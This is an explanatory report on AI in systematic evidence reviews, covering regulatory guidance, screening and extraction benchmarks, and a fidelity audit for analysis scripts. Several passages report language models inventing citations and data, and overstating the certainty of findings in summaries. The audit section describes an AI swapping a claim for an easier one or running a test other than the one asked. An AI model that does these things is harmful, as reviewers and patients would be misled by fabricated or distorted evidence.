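The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence without considering how they will use the model. This avoids the difficulty with Covidence's grade for sorting, because promising careful oversight can lower the influence but cannot make the harm look smaller.

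In the agency's record screening, the question might be which records the reviewers can safely leave unread. Software that settled this alone would have high influence, and a missed study could affect a programme offered to large numbers of healthy people. Having a person judge every record independently would greatly lower that influence, while checking a sample, as Drug B's manufacturer does, would lower it much less. A sample can show that a filling line has drifted, but it is poor at finding rare items. If the software rejected 4,950 records, 17 of them relevant, a random sample of 200 rejected records would contain none of those 17 about half the time.

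The FDA wants stricter performance criteria, and expects more detail about them, as the risk rises. If people will work with the model, it wants companies to evaluate the people and the model as a team. When the evidence falls short, a company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. The agency would have the same choices if a screening tool failed its test, and the quickest would be to bring back a human reader.

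The FDA's draft guidance was not final in mid-2026. Drug Discovery News listed it as pending, and the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* called it a draft. Several senior officials, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer, had left by then. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures raised doubts about the pace of the agency's AI work, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. Even a final version would only make recommendations, because FDA guidance is not normally binding.

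The idea has spread anyway. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which are also non-binding. According to Infor.pl's Polish summary, *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, the principles include a clear context of use and a risk-based assessment of performance.

The FDA has taken a firmer line in manufacturing, with less room for degrees of risk. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The letter required an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". In Covidence's terms, this rules out the "oversee" mode, however well the agent performs. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical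 Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of whether a firm may review less as it gathers proof that a tool is reliable. The article points out that, without an answer, quality staff have little reason to review less, since the FDA could hold them responsible for a violation.

### A ban by type of model: the EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators have considered ruling out some uses of AI. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that, under the draft, dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models should not be used in critical applications. Dynamic and adaptive models keep changing while in use, and probabilistic ones can give different answers to the same input. The exclusion covered generative AI and large language models, though European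 Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft did not rule out language models in non-critical work.

A sensible argument for such a ban is that testing predicts the later behavior of a fixed model better than that of a model that changes or varies. A manufacturer that tests a fixed model can expect it to treat the same image the same way next month. A ban is also easy to apply, because nobody has to agree on a threshold or measure anything. The "AI must not" column in the health agency's specification has the same advantage. But under a ban, a manufacturer would have to reject a language model even if it made fewer errors than every permitted alternative.

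Many respondents objected along those lines. GMP Publishing reports that they wanted the guidance to consider how critical a task is and what the model is for, instead of prohibiting particular technologies. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The EMA has been reassessing the exclusion, with a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and expected a final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). On 19 October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide, still treated the July 2025 draft as the current text. The exclusion was therefore still a proposal, and the EMA may soften it.

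### CESAR's thresholds

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, writes in *Right tool, right job* that people who produce systematic reviews have not agreed on how well a tool must perform. For now, the RAISE guidance sorts uses of AI into five groups: acceptable with a brief justification, needing human verification, needing validation within the review itself, suitable only for exploratory or supplementary work, and unacceptable. The current advice for every generative AI tool is to "proceed with mitigations". Review authors must either verify the output or test the tool in their own review.

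Cochrane is running such a test on a larger scale. The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods (CESAR) will compare AI tools with the usual human process in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026. For title and abstract screening, full-text screening, and data extraction, the researchers will compare people working alone with a semi-automated and a fully automated version.

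CESAR is an adaptive platform study, a design that medical researchers used to test several COVID-19 treatments at once. It compares all the AI tools with the same human group. The researchers can drop a weak tool after an interim analysis and add a new one without starting again, which helps because developers may update their tools before an ordinary study is finished. The study began with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and has five in reserve.

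Flemyng gives the following stopping rules. Sensitivity means recall, and specificity is the share of irrelevant items that a tool correctly rejects.

| Measure | Futility boundary | Non-inferiority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction: sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Extraction: share of major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |
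| Usability score | Below 57 | Below 75 |

The futility boundary is the minimum acceptable performance, and the researchers compare it with the tool's measured result. The non-inferiority margin is the performance they hope for, and they compare it with the most optimistic figure the data allow. For sensitivity, that figure is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For the accuracy measures, the researchers drop a tool if it fails either comparison.

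Suppose a screening tool keeps 43 of 50 relevant studies. Its sensitivity of 86% is above the futility boundary, but the tool fails because its confidence interval reaches only about 94%, short of the required 95%. A tool that keeps 46 of 50 has a sensitivity of 92% and stays in the study because its interval extends beyond 95%. If it kept 460 of 500, its sensitivity would be the same, but the larger sample would narrow the interval to end at about 94%, and the researchers would drop it.

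A tool can therefore survive an interim analysis because the researchers don't yet have enough data to rule it out. This is reasonable for CESAR, which is deciding whether a tool deserves further testing. Covidence was deciding whether to let software exclude studies from real reviews, so it was also reasonable to withhold a feature when in doubt. The health agency should not treat a tool's survival in CESAR as permission to let it screen alone, since even the feature that Covidence withheld would have passed on average recall.

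CESAR's thresholds have varied between presentations. Gartlehner's slides for the US National Academies, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, give 90% and 98% for sensitivity in extraction, and a margin of 2.5% for major errors. Anyone who borrows CESAR's numbers should record which version they used.

According to the same slides, RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. Gartlehner, who leads the study, reports no personal financial relationship with either tool. Setting the stopping rules in advance gives some protection against favouritism.

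CESAR had no results when the protocol appeared. Its most useful results may be those showing how errors affect a review's conclusions. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner explains that many people consider AI acceptable if it leaves a review's findings unchanged, but that nobody has yet measured how often it changes them. The researchers will grade errors as major, moderate or inconsequential and trace their effects on meta-analyses and certainty ratings. They will also repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results vary.

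### Who should set "good enough", and against what standard

CESAR's researchers took their sensitivity thresholds from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis. According to the slides, they set the futility boundary at the 25th percentile of the answers and the non-inferiority margin at the 75th. Covidence also surveyed its users to choose 98% recall for automatic exclusion.

A survey is better than letting the tool's developer choose the number, but it measures expectations, and people may expect more of software than they achieve themselves. In the trial of single-reviewer screening, people working alone missed 13% of relevant studies. A tool that missed as many would fall well short of CESAR's 95%. A survey of reviewers also leaves out the people the decision affects, such as patients who might have an unnecessary operation because a review overlooked a trial.

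It would be a mistake for the agency to reject every tool that might miss a relevant study, because the human process it would keep instead misses studies too. Perfection is also hard to measure, because the decisions a tool is tested against usually come from people. Covidence notes that human reviewers agree on screening decisions only about 80% of the time. If software keeps a relevant study that two people wrongly rejected, the test may count that as the software's error.

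When nobody will look at the records that software rejects, the software should also have a lower error rate than the average human reviewer. Covidence argues that people's errors are varied, so a second reviewer catches many of them, while software tends to repeat the same misunderstanding across many records. Suppose six trials in the agency's search used an older name for the disease. Two people might each overlook one or two, probably different ones. Software that did not recognise the name could reject all six, and running it again would not help. Human reviewers can also share a misunderstanding, for example if they learned the criteria from the same colleague.

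In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, not yet guidance, on medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in realistic conditions. It is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach suits devices whose mistakes come to light in use. Monitoring would help less with software that screens studies, because a wrongly excluded study is seldom noticed.

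The fairest comparison for the agency is between whole ways of working, such as two people against one person with AI. It should cover which studies each arrangement misses as well as how many. A methodologist could run both arrangements on the records of an earlier review that the agency trusts, then repeat the synthesis without the studies each one missed. The agency might accept software missing three small trials if the finding barely changed, but a recall of 98% would not reassure it if the software had missed the only trial that reported deaths.

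The supplier should not be the only judge of the result. Flemyng's reasons to reject a tool include performance claims that rest solely on the developers' own studies. By that standard, the agency would want outside evidence even for Covidence's sponsor suggestions. The reviewers who would save time also have an interest in the result.

The agency's board should therefore set the threshold, because it answers for the decision on the programme. The board does not need to understand confidence intervals. It could decide that it will not tolerate missing a trial that reports serious harm, and let the methodologist work out what test would show whether a tool meets that requirement. Flemyng advises setting thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a team that has already seen a tool score 94% can easily conclude that 94% is enough.

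## Finding and screening evidence

A screening tool cannot recover a study that the search missed, even if the tool meets the board's threshold. The health agency therefore has to limit AI's role in the search that produces its 5,000 records, as well as in the screening that reduces them to 50.

### How AI searches, and what it misses

A language model can draft a Boolean query (a string of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT) for a librarian to correct and run in a database such as PubMed. The database returns every record that matches, and anyone can repeat the search. Semantic search tools instead look for papers close in meaning to the question, so they can find a paper that uses none of the searcher's words. Research agents, often sold as "deep research", run a search, read some of the results, write new searches and deliver a report with citations.

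In published tests, semantic tools and agents miss too many studies to replace a librarian's search. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models, on the topics of four finished reviews. On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the studies included in those reviews, while the original searches had found 94.5%. But a larger share of Elicit's results was relevant (41.8%, against 7.55% for the original searches), and it found some included studies that the original searches had missed.

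Agents are appealing because they are fast, but they can miss relevant studies. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* compared ChatGPT with two human reviewers on a dental implant topic. ChatGPT took 19 minutes to search PubMed and select articles, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. ChatGPT found 11 of the 23 relevant studies and added two articles that were irrelevant or did not exist.

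Newer agents do not do much better. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested whether seven agents could find the 19 papers behind a published table on how calcium binds to a heart protein. Each agent tried five times and could list up to 20 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding an average of 53.7% of the papers, but its runs ranged from seven papers (37%) to 14 (74%). GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9%, and Edison, an agent designed for literature searches, averaged 29.5%.

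This was a harsh test on a single narrow topic, and some of the papers the agents chose instead may have been just as useful. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reference lists are a poor standard because they are incomplete and idiosyncratic. But that doesn't explain why the same agent found twice as many of the listed papers on one day as on another.

Limited access may explain some of the gap. Of the real papers that the seven agents cited, 63% were free to read. An agent without a login for a subscription database cannot return records held only there, and it may not report the omission. The agency's specification should therefore list the databases and require a log of the exact query, the date and the number of records for each.

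An agent can also focus its searches too narrowly and miss relevant papers. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find papers that had inspired new research. About half of the target papers did not appear in any search. Of the target papers that an agent did see, about two-thirds came from the first search, which used the question as written, and later searches added few. In one example, the later searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the key papers.

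At the agency, an AI agent might search for "benefits of early detection", read several favourable trials and then look for more about those trials, without ever searching for overdiagnosis. Every outcome in the protocol, including harms, needs its own search, so a librarian can catch the omission by comparing the agent's queries with the protocol's outcomes.

### A second search by another method

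An agent is probably best used as a second search, because different methods miss different studies. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found that ChatGPT-5 and human systematic reviews in cardiology shared only 42% of their references. Nearly all of the shared articles were highly relevant, and the articles that only one method found suggested that each could add to the other.

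*Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses* is a draft by Grainger and Singsaas for staff at the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research. They say that AI tools can complement searches of structured databases but should not replace them. They also warn that semantic tools may favour well-published, Western or English-language research, so a second search with the same kind of tool might repeat the first one's bias.

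Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of how many relevant studies both missed. Suppose the librarian finds 45 relevant studies and the agent finds 20, of which 18 are among the librarian's 45. The librarian's search found 90% of the agent's studies, so its recall may be about 90%, which implies 50 relevant studies in total. The two searches found 47 between them, leaving about three. The true number missed is probably higher, because both methods tend to find well-known studies and miss obscure ones.

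### Ranking and exclusion

Software can rank the records and keep them all, or it can exclude some. A common ranking method is active learning, which the free tool ASReview uses. As reviewers label records relevant or irrelevant, the software moves similar records up or down the list.

In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches of 25 Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank all 144,120 abstracts. The top 15% contained 79% of the main reports of included studies. But the lowest-ranked main report came after 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplementary report after 96%. Sung and colleagues could not explain why some included studies ranked so low.

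Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview on ten of the reviews, reading no more than the first 500 records in each. Those records made up about 6% of the total and contained 89% of the included publications. The other 11% might have appeared soon afterwards or near the end. They conclude that people still need to review every abstract, which is right for a review that must find every eligible study. A team that can accept missing a small, known share of eligible studies could stop earlier, but it needs a rule for when to stop.

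A simple rule is to stop screening after, say, 200 irrelevant records in a row, but this can miss a study that the software has misjudged and ranked thousands of places further down. Statistical rules can address this by drawing a random sample from the unread records. *PARIS* (2026), a paper on automating reviews, notes that such rules trade additional effort against the risk of missing records.

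Checking recall can take a lot of reading. Suppose the agency's reviewers have read the top 1,000 records and found 47 relevant studies, and the board wants 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. The reviewers could miss two studies, because 47 of 49 is 96%, but not three, because 47 of 50 is 94%. If three relevant studies remained among the 4,000 unread records, a random sample of a fraction *f* of those records would miss all three with a probability of about (1 − *f*)³, which falls to 5% when *f* is 63%. The reviewers would therefore have to read about 2,500 more records and find nothing relevant, so ranking would save them only 30% of the reading. If the board accepted 90% recall, the sample would shrink to about 1,600.

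Exclusions are harder to check if nobody can see what the software rejected. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that deep research tools do not record which studies they exclude. The system it describes gives a reason for every screening decision. The agency's specification already requires a supporting sentence for each decision. If the agency let AI exclude records, it would also need to keep the rejected ones where reviewers can search and restore them.

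The agency should also check some of the rejected records. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI agents in software development, checked 100 papers that its AI pipeline had excluded. One was relevant, which suggested that about seven of the 669 exclusions were wrong. But this is weak evidence, because even if the sample was random, the true number could be as high as 36, in a review that included only 92 papers. Targeted checks can help where random ones are weak. The agency could search its rejected records for "death", "overdiagnosis" and every older name for the disease.

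### How well language models screen

The strongest result comes from otto-SR, a system for screening studies and extracting their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that, on 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant records. Cao's conference abstract of the same title (2026) describes the human workflow as "dual", the kind in which two people screen. At these recall rates, the agency would keep 48 of its 50 studies with otto-SR and 41 with the researchers.

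Cao's team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, covering 146,276 records, in two days. Two people checked the output. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have been published after the originals. The new evidence made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant. Reviews done by people alone can therefore reach the wrong conclusion because they miss studies.

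Across 12 reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies, but the upper quartile was 0.25, which suggests that about a quarter of the reviews lost at least one. The developers tested the system themselves.

Results are weaker when the eligibility criteria require more interpretation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) examines screening for a review of how people find social meaning in one another's gaze. Many papers mention gaze without studying its social meaning, so screeners could not rely on keywords. The lead reviewer, a team of four student assistants who divided the records, and seven AI runs all screened the same 1,131 records, of which 316 were eligible.

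The lead reviewer kept 82.9% of the eligible records, the students 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 82.6% when it received files of about 100 records. GPT-5.4 kept only 66.8% when it received all the records in one file. The experiment cannot prove that file size caused the drop, but the agency should still specify how many records a tool receives at once and test it that way. When Figalová and colleagues repeated the smaller-file run, recall was almost the same, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones, so a tool with stable recall can still miss different studies each time.

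Choosing a newer model may help less than expected. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,726 papers from 24 reviews. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the original reviewers and 0 means no better than chance, the newer models averaged 0.365, compared with 0.347 for seven older models. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have held them back, although the researchers' earlier work found that more reasoning made little difference. Scores varied more between reviews than between models. Recall also varied between reviews for the exclusion feature that Covidence withheld.

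A screening rule written by people can lose a larger share of the relevant articles than the model does, as happened in a health economics study. A team repeated a finished review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer, replacing one of the two screeners with a Nested Knowledge model. The model's recall on 1,307 titles and abstracts was between 82% and 87%. The team had no dedicated tool for screening full texts, so it included an article only if the software found a passage on every part of the review question, such as the population and the outcome. This rule kept 17 of the 61 relevant articles.

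Any test of a model before use should measure recall separately from overall agreement. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, a protocol for a review of psychological treatments, requires two models to agree with human reviewers on at least 90% of a calibration set, and with each other on at least 95%. The team will also measure recall, and people will check the models' output. Agreement alone would be a poor test on the agency's records, because only 1% are relevant and a model that rejected everything would agree with the agency's reviewers 99% of the time.

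The protocol's calibration set is 10% of the records. At the agency, that would be 500 records with about five relevant studies, too few to measure recall. Records from several earlier reviews on similar questions would give a better test.

### People miss studies too

People also miss many relevant studies, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. Single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies in the randomised trial of abstract screening, and the people in Figalová's study missed 17% or 18%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which drew on 23 Cochrane reviews, the best human recall on a development set of 800 records was 77.5%, while the best model recall was 100%. An organisation that lets one person screen alone has little reason to reject a well-tested model just because it makes mistakes.

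Two people together miss far fewer studies, though. Figalová and colleagues calculated how many eligible records each pair would have kept if one member's vote were enough to keep a record.

| Pair | Eligible records kept | Records left to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and students | 98.1% | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 648 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 648 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 548 |

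Replacing the second person in the lead reviewer's pair with GPT-5.4 lowered recall by less than one percentage point, while using GPT-5.4 twice lowered it much more. But the lead reviewer made the final judgement on every full text, which may have inflated the measured recall of the pairs that included her. True recall may be lower for every pair, since nobody read the full texts of records that all four of the original screening workflows had rejected.

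This supports the agency's cautious specification, in which a person reads every record and AI acts as the second reader. The lead reviewer took about a minute per record, so a person would need almost 90 hours to read 5,000. Using AI instead of a second person would save roughly that much time.

The rule for combining decisions matters as much as who makes them. Requiring votes from both the lead reviewer and the students would have kept only 67% of the eligible records. Some teams let software decide when several models agree, and send people only the disagreements. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* tests this approach. The approach could save a lot of reading, but Huotala and colleagues warn that models share much of their training data and probably make some of the same mistakes. Agreement between models to exclude a record is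 therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Results from otto-SR suggest that AI alone could eventually screen records better than two people when a question has clear criteria. The agency could let the AI reject records once it had passed an independent test on similar reviews.

### Invented references

Besides missing studies, a language model can invent them, which adds support that does not exist. It can compose a reference from patterns in its training data, with a plausible title, a real journal and the name of someone who works in the field. Romanov and colleagues checked every citation from their seven agents. Five agents invented none, but GLM-5.2 invented 20 of its 69 and Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60. Another 31 of Qwen's citations referred to real papers but had the wrong author, year or journal, so only two were correct. In the cardiology test, ChatGPT-5 invented citations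 when the researchers asked for long lists, so asking for a fixed number of sources is risky.

Fabricated references have reached official reports. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Neither Deloitte nor the government department opened every cited work before publication, though either could have.

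Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented citations. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the company found 100 invented citations in more than fifty papers, each approved by three to five reviewers. The paper also cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Reviewers mostly assess a paper's argument and methods, and may assume that its authors have checked the bibliography.

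Software can do the first check for invented references. The AI conference ICLR ran an automated check in 2026 and rejected papers confirmed to contain them, but *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that ICLR also reported a significant rate of false alarms. A person should therefore look up each flagged reference before anyone accuses an author or deletes a source.

*Multicomponent nursing interventions and frailty-related outcomes in older adults*, a published review, went further than most. It used a research agent to help with searching and screening, and reports that its authors verified all study selection decisions and validated every citation against PubMed and CrossRef, a registry of published works. The citation check confirms that a work exists and that its details are right, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

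To check a citation, someone has to open the source and find the passage. The agency could extend its page-reference rule, which now covers extracted data, to every citation, and have the reviewer who accepts the text compare each citation with the original. At five minutes per source, checking 50 studies would take about four hours.

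## Extracting, analysing and summarising evidence

Once the health agency has the relevant studies, its reviewers need something to check each later step against. They can check an extracted number against the page of the study it came from, and a calculation against the analysis plan. They need to check a summary against someone's judgement of what the evidence shows overall, but the AI may write its draft before anyone has formed that judgement.

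### Extraction

People make many mistakes when they extract data. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites error rates of about 35% for one reviewer working alone, 16–24% when a second person checks the first reviewer's work, and 14–16% when two people extract the data independently.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested whether AI could replace the person who first extracts the data. Their "study within reviews" compared two methods inside six systematic reviews already under way. For the same 63 studies, people extracted the data in the usual way, while Anthropic's Claude filled in a second set of forms for a person to verify. Adjudicators then compared 9,341 entries without knowing which method had produced them. The table combines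 the published results with figures from Gartlehner's slides.

| Measure | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data correctly extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 34 hours for the agency's 50 studies. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, however, the median time rose from 60 minutes to 85.

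Gartlehner defines a major error as one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. The reviews averaged 148 entries per study, so the agency would have about 7,400 entries if it used a similar form. It could expect roughly 185 major errors with AI and 200 without it. CESAR's researchers plan to drop an AI tool if its sensitivity is below 92%. Neither the method with AI nor the one without it reached that level, although the two studies may count missing items differently.

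Both accuracy figures are probably a little too high. The adjudicators opened the original article only when the two methods disagreed, which happened for 23% of entries, so a mistake that both methods made would have counted as correct. The models are also old, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a protocol for a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 randomised trials. The researchers will also repeat some extractions a week and a month later to see whether the answers change.

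The most common error in both methods was leaving out information. The page references in the agency's specification help a reviewer catch wrong numbers, but they don't help with omissions, because an entry of "not reported" has no page reference to check. The reviewer should therefore search the study for each item that AI marks as missing, starting with deaths and other harms.

Calculated numbers have no page to cite either. In one of Gartlehner's examples, Claude worked out how many women were in each group of a trial by subtracting the men from the total. This was legitimate, but a reviewer looking for the number in the article would not find it. The form needs a separate label for calculated entries, with the formula and a page reference for each number it uses.

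AI extracts a study's results, which matter most, less reliably than its background details. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that ChatGPT-4o made no errors in 82% of background entries, such as who took part, but in only 64% of entries about outcomes. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, agreement with a human reviewer was about 91% for study characteristics and 77.5% for statistical results. These are also older models, but the pattern is a reason to read suppliers' figures closely. Elicit, for example, advertises 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, a list that leaves out results.

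*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) proposes matching the level of automation to the type of data, which seems right. For the agency's background entries, AI and one careful checker should be enough. For outcome data, Cochrane requires two people to extract the data independently, and checking a form that AI has already filled in is not independent extraction. If each study has ten numbers that feed the main results, a second person could extract all 500, a small fraction of the 7,400 entries, without seeing AI's answers.

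### Analysis: the right answer to the wrong question

A statistics package can run the wrong test without making an arithmetical mistake. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains this by separating the claim (what the researcher wants to establish), the artefact (what the computer runs, such as a script) and the verdict (what the software reports, such as "p < 0.05").

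AI can turn a researcher's claim into an artefact, such as a script, which software then runs to reach a verdict. Good software runs the script reliably, but nothing in it ensures that the script tests the researcher's claim. If the script tests something else, the verdict is correct for the script but does not apply to the claim. Fidelity is the match between the claim the researcher meant and what the software checked.

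The problem is clearest in mathematics, where AI translates proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem differs slightly from the original. Eigner and colleagues cite an estimate that used m+4 derivatives in the original but m+5 in the Lean version. They also cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can always determine whether a translation is faithful, so a person has to settle some cases.

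An invented trial shows how the same thing could happen at the agency. Researchers offer a screening test to 10,000 people but not to another 10,000. Of those offered the test, 7,000 take it and 3,000 decline. After ten years, 58 people in the group not offered the test have died of the disease, compared with 40 in the group offered it. Of those 40, 20 had taken the test and 20 had declined it.

The agency wants to know whether offering the test reduces deaths, because a programme can only offer the test, not make people take it. An agent writes a script that compares the 7,000 people who took the test with the 10,000 who had no offer. The death rate is 51% lower among those who took it, with a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 trials if the two groups had the same risk. But people who accept a test may be healthier than those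 who decline. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not gives a reduction of 31% and a p-value of 0.068, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rerunning the agent's script in a second statistics package would not reveal that it makes the wrong comparison, because it would give the same p-value of 0.005.

### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues propose an audit to find such mismatches, with four points at which a person decides. At the first, before any software runs, the person states the claim and what would count as success, and the claim is then frozen. At the agency it might read, "Among everyone offered the test, fewer people die of the disease within ten years than among everyone not offered it." AI may not then swap the claim for an easier one, weaken a test or repair the researcher's argument without approval. Each tool works from the frozen text,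 never from another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them.

Even a careful claim leaves details open, so the framework has 14 default rules for statistics, such as a threshold of 0.05 and no correction for running many tests unless the plan requires one. If an ambiguity could change the answer, the software runs both readings. The agency predicted fewer deaths but didn't specify whether the test should be one-sided, looking only for a reduction, or two-sided, looking for a difference in either direction. With the right groups, the two-sided p-value is 0.068 and the one-sided value is 0.034, so the trial supports the agency's claim only if the test is one-sided.

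At the second decision point, a person reviews these readings and chooses the one they meant. This works well for mathematics but is risky for statistics, because the person can already see which reading gives the result they want. Eigner and colleagues offer some protection by requiring a new run if the claim changes and keeping the old run on record. The agency would do better to fix the direction of the test in its protocol.

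An auditor, which may be another AI system, then compares each artefact with the frozen claim. It sees the claim, the source and the final scripts, but not the reasoning of the system that wrote them. Two of its checks would expose the faulty script:

- **Back-translation** turns the script into a plain sentence: "This compares 7,000 people who took the test with 10,000 who were not offered it." Someone who cannot read code can see that this is the wrong comparison. The sentence is itself a translation, though, and could be wrong.
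- **A perturbation test** changes one piece of the data and runs the script again. If the auditor doubles the deaths among the 3,000 people who declined and the p-value stays at 0.005, the script never used those people, although the claim depends on them.

The auditor proposes one of five verdicts for each claim. If several apply, the one nearest the top of this table wins.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the trial |
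|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact answers a different question | The script leaves out everyone who declined |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the two match | The claim does not define a death "of the disease" |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The right comparison misses the threshold |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by another route | The result comes from a model that the plan did not describe |
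| Faithful | The checks found no difference | The people, outcome and method all match |

A changed statement is a critical fault and halts the audit. At the third decision point, a person chooses to retry, accept the result with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop and list what remains unproven. At the fourth, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper. They also confirm the doubtful entries in a report of whether each decision came from a person or AI.

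There is very little evidence that the framework works. Eigner and colleagues ran only its first part, on two short mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of a certain function is 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.3679, so the software split the claim and found it false as an exact value but true as a rounded one. They did not run the audit on this example, and they describe their statistical tools without evaluating them. They also have not measured how many mismatches the framework finds or how long it takes. In their set-up, the same AI also writes the scripts and the back-translations, so it could misread a claim the same way every time.

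The agency's statistician could still use the simplest parts of the audit, reading a back-translation and running a perturbation test on each main result in a few minutes. To see whether the full audit is worth doing, the agency could plant known faults in some old scripts and count how many the audit finds.

### How language models change what a study found

A summary can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes: dropping the limits on who a finding applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. One of the original articles reported that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people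 with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option".

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Some of these generalisations are harmless, since "lowers" can be a fair summary of "lowered". Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each broader claim was justified, and the models they tested are well out of date.

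Newer models still change how certain a finding sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper sentences and to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. The table shows how often the largest of these models changed the certainty of a sentence.

| Model | News: changed | News: raised | Radiology: changed | Radiology: raised |
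|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
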